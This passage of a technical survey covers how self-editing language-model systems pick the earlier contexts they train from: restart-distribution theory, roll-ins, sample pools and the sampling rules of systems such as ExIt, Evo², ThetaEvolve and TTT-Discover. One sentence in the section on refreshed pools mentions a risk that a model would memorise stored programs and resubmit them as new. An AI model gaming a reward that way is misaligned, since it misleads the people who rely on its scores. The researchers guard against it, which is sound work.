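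Coverage also affects the guaranteed speed of learning. For one basic policy-gradient method, Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of training steps grows with the square of the ratio, so it is about 44 times as large for the mostly-seed mixture as for equal thirds. Their bound for the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update, does not depend on the ratio when every state has its own parameters and the gradients are exact. When the policy can only approximate the best behavior, the bound includes the ratio multiplied by the approximation error.

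Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, changes the policy a little at a time by mixing in a better one. The limit on the number of updates doesn't depend on the restart distribution $\mu$, but the guaranteed quality of the final policy does, so with a poor $\mu$ the algorithm may stop within that limit and still return a bad policy. Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022) later cut the number of samples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ to $1/\varepsilon^3$, but near-optimal performance still requires a suitable restart distribution.

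Such a distribution is hard to find. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a short history on Langford's website, describes the 2002 result as one "given an oracle to the optimal state distribution". Sampling every state equally often needs no oracle, and *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* notes that the ratio is then at most the number of states. That helps with a chain of 50 states, but almost every possible text is gibberish, and an editor gains little from practising on gibberish.

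Kakade and Langford suggest choosing $\mu$ using prior knowledge of which states a good policy tends to visit. They also propose mixing the task's real starting states into $\mu$, which raises the coverage ratio only slightly. If a fifth of the training draws went to the seed context and the rest matched a good editor's states perfectly, the ratio would be at most 1.25.

An editor may also not need training that covers every individual text. Agarwal and colleagues analyse policies that base their choices on a fixed list of features of the state. If the value of every action is a weighted sum of those features, training has to cover the important combinations of features, not each state separately. Some starting distribution always does this with a penalty that depends on the number of features, even when the number of states is infinite. If a language model represents two pages of SQL rules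 in much the same way, practice on one should help with the other. No one has shown that the theorem's conditions hold for a language model, but the theorem suggests why a few thousand stored contexts might be enough.

The algorithm closest to training from a pool is No-Regret Policy Iteration (NRPI), from Ross and Bagnell's 2014 paper. It draws a state from a chosen distribution, tries one action, lets the current policy finish the run, and trains on the resulting cost, so it needs no expert. Ross and Bagnell prove that, after enough iterations, NRPI does as well as any available policy whose states match the chosen distribution. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the match worsens. Over 20 steps, it is too weak to be useful unless that policy's state distribution and the chosen one agree on all but about 2.5% of their probability.

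They also considered updating the starting distribution during training, as a pool of the editor's recent contexts does. If that distribution converged to the states an optimal policy visits, NRPI would find an optimal policy, but they knew of no method that ensured this. A growing edit tree doesn't ensure it either, because it collects the states that the current editor and search reach, and a much better editor might write quite different contexts.

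*Learning to Self-Evolve* also departs from these theorems by rewarding only the immediate gain from one edit, whereas the theorems include an action's effect on the rest of the run.

### Edit models trained on intermediate states

Before language models edited their own instructions, researchers trained smaller models to edit code and text in several steps. They also had to choose a roll-in, the procedure that produces the states on which a policy trains. Their task was easier in one respect, because each training example included the finished text. A program could therefore serve as the expert by comparing any intermediate version with the finished text and working out a correct next edit.

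Yao, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Structural Edits via Incremental Tree Transformations*, trained a model to edit C# code by adding, deleting and copying parts of its syntax tree, the branching structure that a compiler reads. They first trained it on correct sequences of edits. They then applied one iteration of DAgger, mixing the model's edits with the expert's and computing the correct next edit for every state reached. The model learned to undo its mistakes, but it sometimes got stuck deleting and re-adding the same piece. Its average number of edits rose from 7.5 to 11.5.

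Their second method let the model finish before correcting it. If the final code was wrong, the expert continued from there until it was right, and the model trained on those extra steps. The table shows how often each version produced exactly the right code.

| Training data | Correct sequences only | DAgger | Correction after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of examples | 42.3% | 42.7% | 43.9% |
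| All examples | 54.5% | 53.9% | 54.9% |

With all the examples, the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance on a test set of about 10,000 edits. The 1.6-point gain with less data is more convincing. Correcting a finished attempt is also closer to self-editing, where each round starts from a complete context that an earlier round produced. Yao and colleagues suggest that states from the middle of an attempt are too unstable for the model to learn much from them.

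*An Imitation Learning Curriculum for Text Editing with Non-Autoregressive Models* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2022) describes a case where learned roll-ins did harm. Agrawal and Carpuat adapted a translation model to simplify and summarise English text. The model works in repeated passes, moving or deleting words and then inserting new ones. It was originally trained on scrambled versions of the finished text and on the intermediate output of its own two components, but in use it started from the unedited text.

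Agrawal and Carpuat first built the practice states from the unedited text instead of the finished text, keeping the model's own output in the mixture. They then removed that output, so every practice state came from scrambling the unedited text and applying the expert's moves and deletions. The scores below use SARI, which measures how well a system chooses which words to keep, add and delete, on a scale from 0 to 100.

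| Practice states | Simplification | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| From the finished text, with the model's own output | 37.9 | 37.3 |
| From the unedited text, with the model's own output | 39.8 | 36.8 |
| From the unedited text, with the expert's edits | 41.0 | 40.6 |

Replacing the model's output with the expert's edits helped with both simplification and summarisation, while starting from the right kind of text helped only with simplification. Agrawal and Carpuat attribute the harm from learned roll-ins to large early differences between the model's edits and the expert's, which fill the training data with noise. This only seems to contradict the case for training a model on its own states, because their model made only about two edits per text in use, so it had little time to drift, and the scrambling had already exposed it to flawed input.

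The finding suggests that contexts from a weak early editor may be a problem for a self-editing system, because they may be so damaged that a better editor would never encounter anything like them. The comparison isn't exact, because the text-editing model had to imitate a prescribed repair for each state, while an editor trained by reward can try any rewrite. Even so, bad starting contexts would take up training time.

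One compromise is to start training on the expert's states and gradually introduce the model's own. Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interactive Text Generation* for a model that takes turns with a simulated user to revise a sentence. They started with the expert because a poor early policy "visits many unnecessary states", then reduced the expert's share to zero during training. Their main experiments varied how often the user intervened but not the mix of expert and model states, so they don't show how much the gradual change contributed.

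### The sample pool in neural cellular automata

In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev et al. (2020) stored a model's outputs and restarted training from them, without any expert. The model was a small neural network that every cell of a grid applies repeatedly to itself and its neighbours. They trained it to grow a target picture, such as a lizard, from a single live cell. Each state is the model's own output from the previous step, as with a self-edited context.

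In the first experiment, every training run began from the single cell and lasted a limited number of steps. The network learned to grow the picture but had not been trained on what to do with a finished one. When it ran for longer than it had in training, some pictures grew uncontrollably and others decayed, though a few stayed nearly stable.

The second experiment added a sample pool, which at first held only copies of the single-cell seed. Each training step drew a few states from the pool, ran the network on them, and adjusted the network to bring the results closer to the target. The resulting grids then replaced the drawn states in the pool. One state in each batch was always a fresh seed, so that the network kept its ability to grow the picture from the beginning. Over time, the network trained on half-grown, malformed and finished pictures it had produced.

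The networks trained this way could hold the picture for a long time. According to *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, they often gained some ability to repair damage as well, although this experiment did not train them to do so. In a third experiment, Mordvintsev et al. trained that ability directly by damaging some of the states they drew from the pool.

Seed-only training risks this failure, and the pool largely fixed it. Part of the benefit may come from longer runs, since a picture that returns to the pool many times has in effect been through one very long run. The network also had an exact target at every training step, so it could learn from a malformed picture which cells were wrong. An editor starting from a damaged context, by contrast, has only a noisy holdout score.

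## Building the pool and keeping it current

Training an editor on contexts like those it will see in use requires a pool of such contexts. The simplest way to build one is to run an editor for many rounds before training and store everything it writes. The pool can also grow during training, as it did with the neural cellular automata, so that newer versions of the policy supply the later states.

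### A pool built before training

Chen and colleagues grew 200 edit trees on the training problems for database queries and another 200 on those for exam questions. Each tree ran for 20 rounds, and each round added one context, so each type of task had a pool of about 4,000 contexts. They trained a separate editor on each pool, drawing the starting contexts for every training step from it. Every tree started from the same one-sentence seed, so seed contexts make up about 5% of each pool, close to their 4% share of a 25-round chain.

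Chen and colleagues do not say which model wrote these edits or whether they ever rebuilt the trees. They write that they run the rounds of editing "to construct the training dataset" and then sample from the result, which suggests that they built the trees once. The edits most likely came from the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, because training starts from that model, but a stronger model could have written them.

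A starting state also needs a record of the action model's results. The published pseudocode stores each new context with the ten results that prompted the edit, which the action model produced under the parent's instructions. An editor given that pair would read one set of instructions alongside failures produced under another. Elsewhere Chen and colleagues pair each context with its own record, so this may only be a slip in the pseudocode. Running the action model on ten new problems under the stored context would fix the mismatch and take little compute.

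Chen and colleagues don't report how much compute the trees took, but their evaluation settings allow an estimate. The table counts the action model's answers and assumes that each round of data generation used ten problems for the record and 50 for the holdout score, as in evaluation. One column assumes eight answers per holdout problem, a number they mention only for evaluation, and the other assumes one, as in their formula for the score.

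| Answers needed | Eight per holdout problem | One per holdout problem |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 410 | 60 |
| One tree, including the seed's score | 8,600 | 1,250 |
| 200 trees | 1.7 million | 250,000 |
| Scoring every edit made in training | 25.6 million | 3.2 million |

The last row also assumes that an epoch is one pass through the 4,000 nodes. Training ran for four epochs with four edits per node, which gives 64,000 edits. Under either assumption, building the pool takes only 7% to 8% as much compute as scoring those edits. Scoring with one answer per problem takes less compute than scoring with eight, but the scores are much noisier. At an accuracy of 60%, the typical chance error is up to 7 points with one answer, compared with about 2.4 with eight.

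### How a fixed pool goes stale

A pool is stale when an older version of the policy produced its states. The action model's weights never change, so a stored context should score about as well at the end of training as at the start and should cause the same kinds of failure. *Harness-R1* uses this to save compute. It runs the original harness once, stores the results and failure reports, and from then on runs only the patched versions. That store never goes stale, because the editor always starts from the original harness. In a pool of edited contexts, the contexts themselves become outdated, because a better editor would have written different ones.

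LSE's current editor writes every edit it learns from, so the edits are up to date even when the pool is stale. In the gradient formula given earlier, the pool determines only $\mu(s)$, the weight on each starting state, while the average over edits uses the current policy. Training on a stale pool therefore still teaches the editor how to handle each stored context, but some of those contexts are no longer very useful to train on.

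If the untrained model wrote the pool, the pool's contexts closely matched the editor's own when training began, because the editor was that same model. Each update moves the editor further from the model that wrote the pool, so more successful training leaves the pool more out of date. The mismatch is largest for contexts that have been through the most rounds of editing, because any disagreement compounds. If, hypothetically, the old and new editors would make the same kind of edit 90% of the time at each round, only 35% of their runs would match all the way through ten rounds, and 12% through twenty.

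In LSE, the trained editor's best contexts scored about 5 points higher than the untrained editor's on the test databases. If the gap is similar on the training databases, a pool of the untrained editor's contexts contains few as good as those the trained editor reaches late in a run.

*RLPE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B to write prompts. One of its experiments shows how different revising a shared set of prompts can be from revising one's own. The researchers gave several models the same ten prompts, written by the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, and the trained version improved them the most. They then reran each model's own prompts to collect new results and had the model revise them. No model gained more than 3 points on any benchmark, except the untrained one, which gained about 9 on a planning benchmark where its first prompts were weak.

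An editor that trains on a stale pool learns from contexts its earlier versions produced, but in use it edits its current ones. Much of its reward comes from correcting mistakes it no longer makes, so its average gain on the pool overstates how much it can improve its own contexts. The experiment doesn't show that fresher states would have helped, though, because the trained model's own prompts may have had little left to improve.

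In DAgger's terms, a fixed pool written by the initial policy is a single collection round, like the one Yao and colleagues used for their code-editing model. DAgger collects again after each round because each new policy reaches states that the previous one did not. A single round still helps an editor a lot, since it trains on thousands of different pages of rules instead of one sentence. But the pool can't include the contexts that only the trained editor would write, and if training succeeds, those are the ones that matter in use.

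Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence against worrying about staleness. On Reasoning Gym, training on a fixed set of later-round harnesses brought no gain over training on single revisions. Staleness probably doesn't explain this, because training on sequences of revisions as the editor produced them brought no consistent gain either.

### Pools that grow during training

Jiang and colleagues call their method Exploratory Iteration, or ExIt. It has a buffer that starts empty and fills with partial histories. Each of these consists of a task, the model's latest response and any earlier turns of the conversation. A training step works as follows:

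1. If the buffer has reached a minimum size, draw a history from it with a set probability. Otherwise, draw one of the original tasks.
2. If the history has several turns, cut it off after one of them, chosen at random. Jiang and colleagues call this drawing and cutting "selection".
3. Ask the model several times for a better version of the last response. This is the "expansion" step.
4. Score the attempts and use them to update the model's weights.
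5. Add the extended history to the buffer, and update the priority of the history it came from.

The priority is the variance of the attempts' results. For eight attempts that each succeed or fail, the variance is 0.25 when four succeed, 0.11 when one does, and 0 when all or none do, so starting points where the model succeeds about half the time get the highest priority. A new history has no attempts of its own, so it inherits its parent's priority. Once the buffer is full, a new history replaces the lowest-priority entry if its own priority is at least as high.

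This rule also removes many stale entries. Once the model succeeds every time from a stored history, that history's priority falls to zero the next time it is drawn, and it soon drops out of the pool. Entries that aren't drawn keep outdated priorities, but sampling favours high priorities, so the entries that most influence training are also updated most often. The histories don't necessarily become long, however. In the mathematics experiments, the average starting point followed fewer than two revisions throughout training, although Jiang and colleagues later tested the model over 16 revisions.

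*Evo²* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, keeps a limited pool of harnesses as possible parents for new ones. A single model edits the harnesses and reviews how the edits turned out. The edited harnesses join a tree, and the system uses them to refresh the pool at each round of training. The updated model writes the next round's harnesses, so the pool stays current with the model.

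Xu and colleagues choose the pool's contents more deliberately than Jiang and colleagues. They keep harnesses from several depths so that the model practises on both early versions and versions with many accumulated changes. At each depth, they reserve some places for the strongest harnesses and fill the rest by sampling from the others that run. They always keep the original harness. A pool of only the best harnesses would give the model no practice in repairing weak ones, which it has to do whenever one of its own edits goes wrong.

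They also salvage useful states from failed attempts. If one change in a series is invalid, they restore the harness as it stood after the last valid change and let the model continue from there. They don't report the pool's size or a comparison with a simpler pool. Their trained editor built better harnesses than the untrained one, but that comparison doesn't separate the pool's effect from that of the rest of the training procedure.

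Two related systems keep pools of candidate solutions to a single problem instead of contexts. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) trains a model while it searches for better answers to open mathematical problems, such as fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Each stored item is a program that computes an answer, and the model's task is to improve that program.

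ThetaEvolve takes its rules for storing programs from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The rules divide the programs into "islands", groups that develop mostly on their own and occasionally exchange their best members. Within an island, a grid sorts programs by features such as complexity, and each cell keeps only its highest-scoring program. If the database still exceeds its limit, the system deletes the lowest-scoring programs, but never the best one overall or the newest.

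In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) store much less of what their model produces. At each of 50 training steps, the model makes 64 attempts from each of eight starting points, and only the two best from each starting point enter the pool. That adds at most 800 solutions over a run, so the pool's limit of 1,000 has little effect. Strict selection suits them because they want one record-breaking solution and have no further use for the model afterwards. It suits an editor less well, because an editor has to handle whatever contexts it is given, including mediocre ones.

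The table compares the size of each pool with the number of attempts that the system scores in one training step.

| System | Pool capacity | Attempts per step | Place of the original starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Self-Evolve* | about 4,000 | 128 | about 5% of nodes |
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics | 512 | 1,024 | at least half of all draws |
| Xu and colleagues | not reported | not reported | permanent |
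| Wang and colleagues | 10,000 | 512 | no special protection |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | 1,000 | 512 | permanent |

An editor trained only on its recent work could get worse at the first edit, so most of these systems keep the original starting point available. The cellular automata training, for example, includes a fresh seed in each batch. If half of all starting points come from the original tasks, as in ExIt, the coverage ratio from the previous section is at most twice what it would be if they all came from a perfectly matched pool. ThetaEvolve can drop its first program because it uses the trained model mainly to continue the same search.

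### How large the pool should be

Wang and colleagues tested databases of 70 programs (close to OpenEvolve's default), 1,000 programs and 10,000 programs. They used a model with 1.5 billion weights on the circle problem and a matrix problem, with three runs for each setting.

The small database made faster progress at first, because the search returned to its best programs more often. After about 20,000 generated programs it hardly improved, while the larger ones went on to reach better results. The largest discards nothing for low scores until it has received about 10,000 programs, so early on the search spends much of its time on weak ones. Later, the variety of programs in the database gives the search more directions to try. The best size therefore depends on how long the search will run.

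The test is of limited use to developers of editors. Wang and colleagues increased the number of islands and the size of an elite archive along with the database, so capacity may not account for the whole difference. They also ran the test without training, so the model never changed and the database could not go stale. In training, a large pool also has the disadvantage of holding more states from older policies.

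Jiang and colleagues chose their buffer sizes for a model in training. For mathematics, they tried buffers of 100 to 1,024 entries and chose 512. For machine-learning competitions, with only three training tasks, they tried 3 to 64 entries and chose 24 for the full method. The largest buffer wasn't the best in either case, though they don't report how close the alternatives came.

The rules for which programs to keep may matter as much as the pool's capacity. Wang and colleagues also trained the model with a simplified database that ranked programs by score alone, without islands or a varied grid. On the circle problem, the three runs reached an average total radius of 2.05, compared with 2.35 for the full database, and each run did worse than its counterpart. The full database without training averaged 2.03 after 200 steps, so keeping only high scorers removed nearly all the benefit of training,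 at least on this problem.

### What it costs to refresh the pool

On the estimates above, rebuilding LSE's 200 trees before each later epoch would add 20% to 23% to the compute needed to score the training edits. Reusing contexts from training would take much less. Training already produces 64,000 new contexts with holdout scores, 16 times as many as the pool contains, but Chen and colleagues don't describe keeping any of them. To turn one into a starting state, the action model would only have to answer ten more problems for that state's record. ExIt and ThetaEvolve refresh their pools this way, with attempts that had to be scored for training anyway.

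Running the current policy from the start of each task gives the freshest states. *The Pensieve Paradigm* (2026) uses this approach to train a model to manage its own context during long tasks. The current version of the model works through complete tasks, and the system saves a snapshot whenever the model edits its context. The model trains only on these snapshots, with no pool of older ones.

Doing the same for LSE would require about 30% more scoring, because each batch of 32 starting states needs the output of one and a half to two new trees. The delay would be a bigger problem, because a training step normally involves one round of editing and testing, while a new tree needs 20 rounds, one after another. Growing many trees in parallel would not shorten the wait for each tree.

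*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes a version of AlphaZero that collects starting states in the background. AlphaZero learns board games by playing against itself, normally from the opening position. In this version, some processes play complete games and add the positions they consider to an archive, while others train on games that start from archived positions. Neither has to wait for the other, but the archive always lags slightly behind the current policy.

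A small lag in updating the pool may do little harm. OpenEvolve updates its database after each new program, whereas ThetaEvolve generates 512 programs before it updates. Wang and colleagues compared the two without training on the circle problem. After 307,200 programs the results were similar, though OpenEvolve had the better average and ThetaEvolve had the best single run. On the same hardware, generating two thirds as many programs took ThetaEvolve 5.4 hours and OpenEvolve 63.6 hours.

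A full archive needs a rule for what to discard. The AlphaZero researchers tried two. A circular archive overwrites its oldest positions. Reservoir sampling keeps a random sample of everything seen so far. With room for $N$ positions, it stores the $n$th arrival with probability $N/n$, replacing a random entry. If LSE stored its training edits in a circular pool of 4,000, the pool would cover only the last 31 training steps. With a reservoir of the same size, about half the contexts at the end of training would date from the first half. The circular pool matches the current policy better, but the reservoir keeps more variety and is less affected by a bad spell in training.

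A temporary decline in the editor's work matters more when the pool is refreshed, because the editor and the pool influence each other. If an update makes the editor write rambling instructions, those instructions enter the pool and the editor then trains partly on them. That may be useful practice in repair, or it may crowd out the contexts that an editor that works well would meet. Xu and colleagues limit one source of instability by freezing a copy of their model for each round. When they train the model as an editor, the frozen copy acts as the reviewer, and vice versa, so neither role has to adapt to a changing partner.

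Refreshing also makes progress harder to measure. As the contexts in the pool improve, each edit has less room to improve them further, so the average improvement reward can fall while the editor is getting better. With a fixed pool, a rising average at least means the editor is improving on those contexts. Chen and colleagues chose their final editor by its results on a separate development set, which would work with either kind of pool.

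A refreshed pool can also lose variety, because reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs more alike and those outputs become the next starting points. Wang and colleagues gave a negative score to any program that matched a stored one, because they saw a risk that the model would memorise successful programs from the database and submit them as new. In up to half of the revision steps, Jiang and colleagues ask the model for an approach that differs significantly from the last, and their full method adds a bonus for unusual responses. In the machine-learning competitions, this raised the average distance between starting programs from 0.10 to 0.13 on their measure of similarity.

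Holdout scores for edited contexts are also noisy, whereas checking a circle packing in these mathematical searches gives the same result every time. A pool that reserves places for its highest scorers will therefore collect some contexts that were merely lucky. Scoring a context a second time before giving it a lasting place would catch many of these, but it would take another 400 answers per context.

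## Choosing which earlier state to start from

A pool may hold thousands of contexts, but each training step starts from only a few of them. LSE draws 32 at a time. The rule for drawing them determines $\mu$, the distribution of starting states, so different rules can train editors on quite different kinds of editing, even from the same pool.

With $N$ stored nodes, the simplest rule gives every node $n$ the same probability:

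$$p(n) = \frac{1}{N}.$$

*Learning to Self-Evolve* describes uniform sampling in its main text. This rule needs no scores and keeps the mixture of states that the tree search produced. According to an appendix, random draws gave a weak training signal early on, so Chen and colleagues switched to a rule that favors some nodes over others.

### Four ways to set priorities

LSE's rule compares each node with the best one in its own tree. If $\bar R(n)$ is the holdout score of node $n$ and $\mathcal{G}(n)$ is the tree that contains it, the gap is

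$$\Delta(n) = \max_{m \in \mathcal{G}(n)} \bar R(m) - \bar R(n).$$

Chen and colleagues call this gap the node's improvement potential, and they prefer the nodes where it is largest. They don't give exact probabilities. The simplest version would make them proportional to the gap:

$$p(n) = \frac{\Delta(n)}{\sum_m \Delta(m)}.$$

Comparing a node's score with the best score in its tree accounts for the difficulty of the database. A context that scores 45% on a hard database may be about as good as any, while one that scores 60% on an easy database may lack a rule that another branch has already found. But the best score in a tree is only what an earlier editor reached in 20 rounds. If none of that editor's changes helped, the seed has a gap of zero, even if a better editor could improve it a lot.

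In ExIt, a starting point's priority is the variance of the results that the model's attempts from it produced. Jiang and colleagues turn these priorities into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\kappa S_i}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa S_j}}, \qquad S_i = \mathrm{Var}(r_1, \dots, r_G).$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_G$ are the results of $G$ attempts from starting point $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly priority affects the choice. At $\kappa = 0$, every starting point is equally likely. The variance of results between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25, so at $\kappa = 1$ the highest-priority starting point is at most 1.28 times as likely to be chosen as the lowest-priority one. Jiang and colleagues list their other settings but not $\kappa$. The priorities need no extra computation, because training has to score the attempts anyway.

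Xu and colleagues, the developers of Evo², reserve a share $\rho$ of all draws for the root, which is the original harness. They divide the rest among the other harnesses in the pool according to a weight $w$:

$$p(h) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } h \text{ is the root,} \\[4pt] (1-\rho)\,\dfrac{w(h)}{\sum_u w(u)} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad w(h) = \epsilon + \left|\hat V(h) - \tfrac12\right|.$$

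$\hat V(h)$ is the harness's average task score, and the small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that every harness can be chosen. The weight grows as the average score moves away from one half, so the model practices more on both strong and weak harnesses. Xu and colleagues don't report $\rho$ or $\epsilon$.

The rule's reference point is fixed at one half, so its effect depends on the benchmark. Xu and colleagues' best harness solved 82% of held-out tasks on Polyglot, a coding benchmark, so strong harnesses there can score far above one half. On SWE-bench Verified, their best harness solved 48%. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, a harness that solved 20% of those tasks would get about five times the weight of the best one.

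Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their method TTT-Discover. They adapted its rule from PUCT, which AlphaZero uses to decide which moves to examine. Each stored solution $s$ receives the value

$$Q(s) + c\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)},$$

and the search starts from the solutions with the highest values. $Q(s)$ is the reward of the best solution that the model has produced directly from $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if the model hasn't tried yet. $P(s)$ depends on rank. In a pool of $N$ solutions, the best gets $N$ shares, the second best $N-1$, and so on down to one. The search has expanded $s$ or its descendants $n(s)$ times, out of $T$ expansions in all. $R_{\max} - R_{\min}$ is the range of rewards in the pool, and $c$ is 1.

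The second term shrinks as the search explores a solution and its descendants, as in an upper confidence bound. AlphaZero uses the average result for $Q$, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues use the best result because they want one outstanding solution, even if most attempts fail. To keep each batch varied, they never put a solution in the same batch as its ancestors or descendants.

*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) applies nearly the same rule in a system closer to self-editing. The model being trained reads summaries of a stored solution and suggests high-level changes, and a second model with fixed weights carries them out.

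### One tree under each rule

In this invented example, a seed context scores 0.50. An editor revises it in two separate ways, producing node 1 (0.62) and node 2 (0.45). It then revises node 1 to get node 3 (0.66), and node 3 to get node 4 (0.60).

Under LSE's rule, the gaps are 0.16 for the seed and 0.04, 0.21, 0 and 0.06 for the four edited nodes. Under Evo², with an assumed root share of 0.2 and an assumed constant of 0.05, the edited nodes have weights of 0.17, 0.10, 0.21 and 0.15.

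Applying ExIt's rule requires another assumption, because a context's score doesn't show how much scores vary after it is edited. Suppose nearly every edit of node 2 fixes the same obvious fault, so the resulting scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. Edits of node 3 sometimes help and sometimes break a good rule, so their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. For the seed, node 1 and node 4, assume standard deviations of 3, 5 and 4 points. With scores expressed as fractions, the variances range from 0.0004 to 0.0064, so $\kappa = 10$ would give every node between 19% and 21% of the draws. The table therefore uses $\kappa = 200$.

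| | Seed | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout score | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Uniform, share of draws | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| LSE, proportional to the gap | 34% | 9% | 45% | 0% | 13% |
| ExIt, by variance | 13% | 19% | 12% | 40% | 15% |
| Evo² | 20% | 22% | 13% | 27% | 19% |
| TTT-Discover, value of the node | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

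LSE's rule favours node 2, the worst context. The rules of ExIt and Evo² both favour node 3, the best context: ExIt's because that node's edits vary most, and Evo²'s because that node's score is furthest from one half.

TTT-Discover's rule picks node 1. Its only child scored 0.66, whereas node 3's only child scored 0.60. Node 1 is second in rank, and the search has expanded it or its descendants twice, so its value is

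$$0.66 + 0.21 \times \frac{4}{15} \times \frac{\sqrt 5}{3} \approx 0.70.$$

Node 4 comes close because nobody has tried editing it yet. But if the batch needed a second starting point, it would have to be node 2, because every other node is an ancestor or descendant of node 1. In a pool of hundreds of solutions, the exclusion would rarely leave so few choices.

### Strong learning signals or realistic states

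When LSE is in use, its search would choose starting contexts differently from its training rule. With an exploration weight of 0.1 and the holdout test counted as a node's first visit, the upper-confidence-bound search would next edit node 3, the one node the proportional rule never draws. The average starting context in training would score 0.50, no better than the seed, while the search would continue from a context scoring 0.66. Chen and colleagues built their pool so that the editor would train on contexts like those it meets in use, but a preference for low scores works against that aim.

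Each choice suits its purpose, since the goal of a search is a high score after the edit, while LSE's training reward depends on the gain. An edit that raises node 2 by 15 points brings it only to 0.60, which doesn't help a search that already has 0.66. Raising node 3 by one point gives the search a new best score, but the reward is too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Each score is based on 400 answers, so the typical chance error in the difference between two scores is up to about 3.5 points.

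Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, gives the mathematical case for choosing states by learning signal. Suppose a model makes several attempts at a problem and a share $p$ of them succeed. Many training methods compare each attempt with the group's average, so a success has an advantage of $1-p$ and a failure has $-p$. The average squared advantage is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

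ExIt uses this variance as its priority. When it is zero, the model learns nothing from the group. *Thinking Seeds* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$ for $G$ independent attempts with success rate $p$. For eight attempts, that is 66% when the success rate is 5% and 10% when it is 25%.

Fatemi tested this priority on 1,000 mathematics problems with a seven-billion-parameter model. Over 250 training steps, the prioritised version almost always scored higher than uniform sampling on two benchmarks. The test was small, and Fatemi notes that prioritisation also makes the updates larger. Some of the advantage may therefore come from an effectively higher learning rate.

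For an editor, the counterpart of $p(1-p)$ is the variance in score among different edits of the same context. LSE's gap measures something else. If every edit of node 2 gained 15 points, the rewards would be large, but no edit would be better than another. The average update would then be zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{c' \sim f_\psi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\nabla_\psi \log f_\psi(c' \mid s)\big] = 0,$$

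so a reward that is the same for every edit cancels out.

The gap may still be a good guide early in training. A weak editor will fix some of node 2's faults and miss others, and differences of 10 points between edits are easy to detect. Later, the editor may repair node 2 every time, but the gap will still be 0.21 because the stored scores don't change. ExIt's rule would lower the priority of such a node.

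Fatemi's priority is highest at one half, where the weight in Evo² is lowest. The two rules don't conflict, because Fatemi's $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, while Evo² uses the accuracy of the harness before the edit. A harness that solves half its tasks may be easy or hard to improve.

The argument for starting from realistic states is that the editor's performance depends only on the states it meets in use. If training gives node 3 no weight, the coverage ratio is infinite and the guarantee from the theory of restart distributions no longer holds. Like the seed, low-scoring contexts may also encourage the bad habit of replacing the whole text instead of improving it.

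But which states are realistic depends on the search method. An editor in a linear chain has to repair a context like node 2, while a tree search can abandon it. LSE's preference for low-scoring nodes therefore suits a chain better than the tree search that Chen and colleagues used. With tree search, their trained editor still beat the untrained one by about 5 points on BIRD, so practice on weak contexts didn't prevent it from learning to improve strong ones. They did not report a full training run with uniform sampling, which would show whether the preference helped.

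Other searches visit a wider range of states. In *Hyperagents* (2026), where agents rewrite their own code, the system picks the next parent at random, favoring agents with higher scores and fewer working children. To match this search, training would need to start from a broader mixture of states than it would for a search that nearly always edits the best context.

No search rule has proved best in general. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei et al., 2026) compared 30 search procedures on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. Its baseline always edited the best program so far. LSE's tests of tree search did not include this comparison. Rules like TTT-Discover's beat the baseline in some cases, especially on one geometry problem, but no procedure reliably beat it across all twelve combinations of model and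 problem. Occasional random choices helped in some cases and hurt in others.

Gupta and colleagues kept the models' weights fixed, so they tested search rules, not training. Their result is still a reason not to fit the starting states too closely to one search rule, because the best rule for an editor may change with the task.

A high-scoring context also isn't necessarily a good one to edit. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) points out that a coding agent's benchmark score can differ from its potential for further self-improvement. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this by applying the same editing process to different agents in four pools. The highest-scoring agent didn't lead to the largest average improvement in any of the pools. This is partly to be expected, since the highest-scoring agent has the least room to improve and may owe part of its score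 to luck. But the result supports using rules that take account of how earlier edits turned out, as those of ExIt and TTT-Discover do.

Even a perfect match with the current policy's states has a drawback, because training narrows a model's behaviour. Yang and colleagues had an earlier version of a model write the first half of each solution and the final version complete it. With at least eight attempts per problem, this solved more of the difficult problems than the final version did alone. With fewer attempts, neither approach was consistently better. An editor might similarly benefit from unusual contexts, since a tree search keeps the best of many edits.

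Yang and colleagues' training method mixes both kinds of state. Every $T$ steps, the current model writes responses for the next $T$ batches. The first batch is ordinary training. For the others, they cut the responses short and let the newest version of the model continue from there. If $d$ is the distribution of states in ordinary training and $d_\rho$ the one that results from these restarts, the overall weighting is

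$$\frac{1}{T}\,d + \frac{T-1}{T}\,d_\rho.$$

A larger $T$ brings in older states but leaves less weight on those that only the current model reaches.

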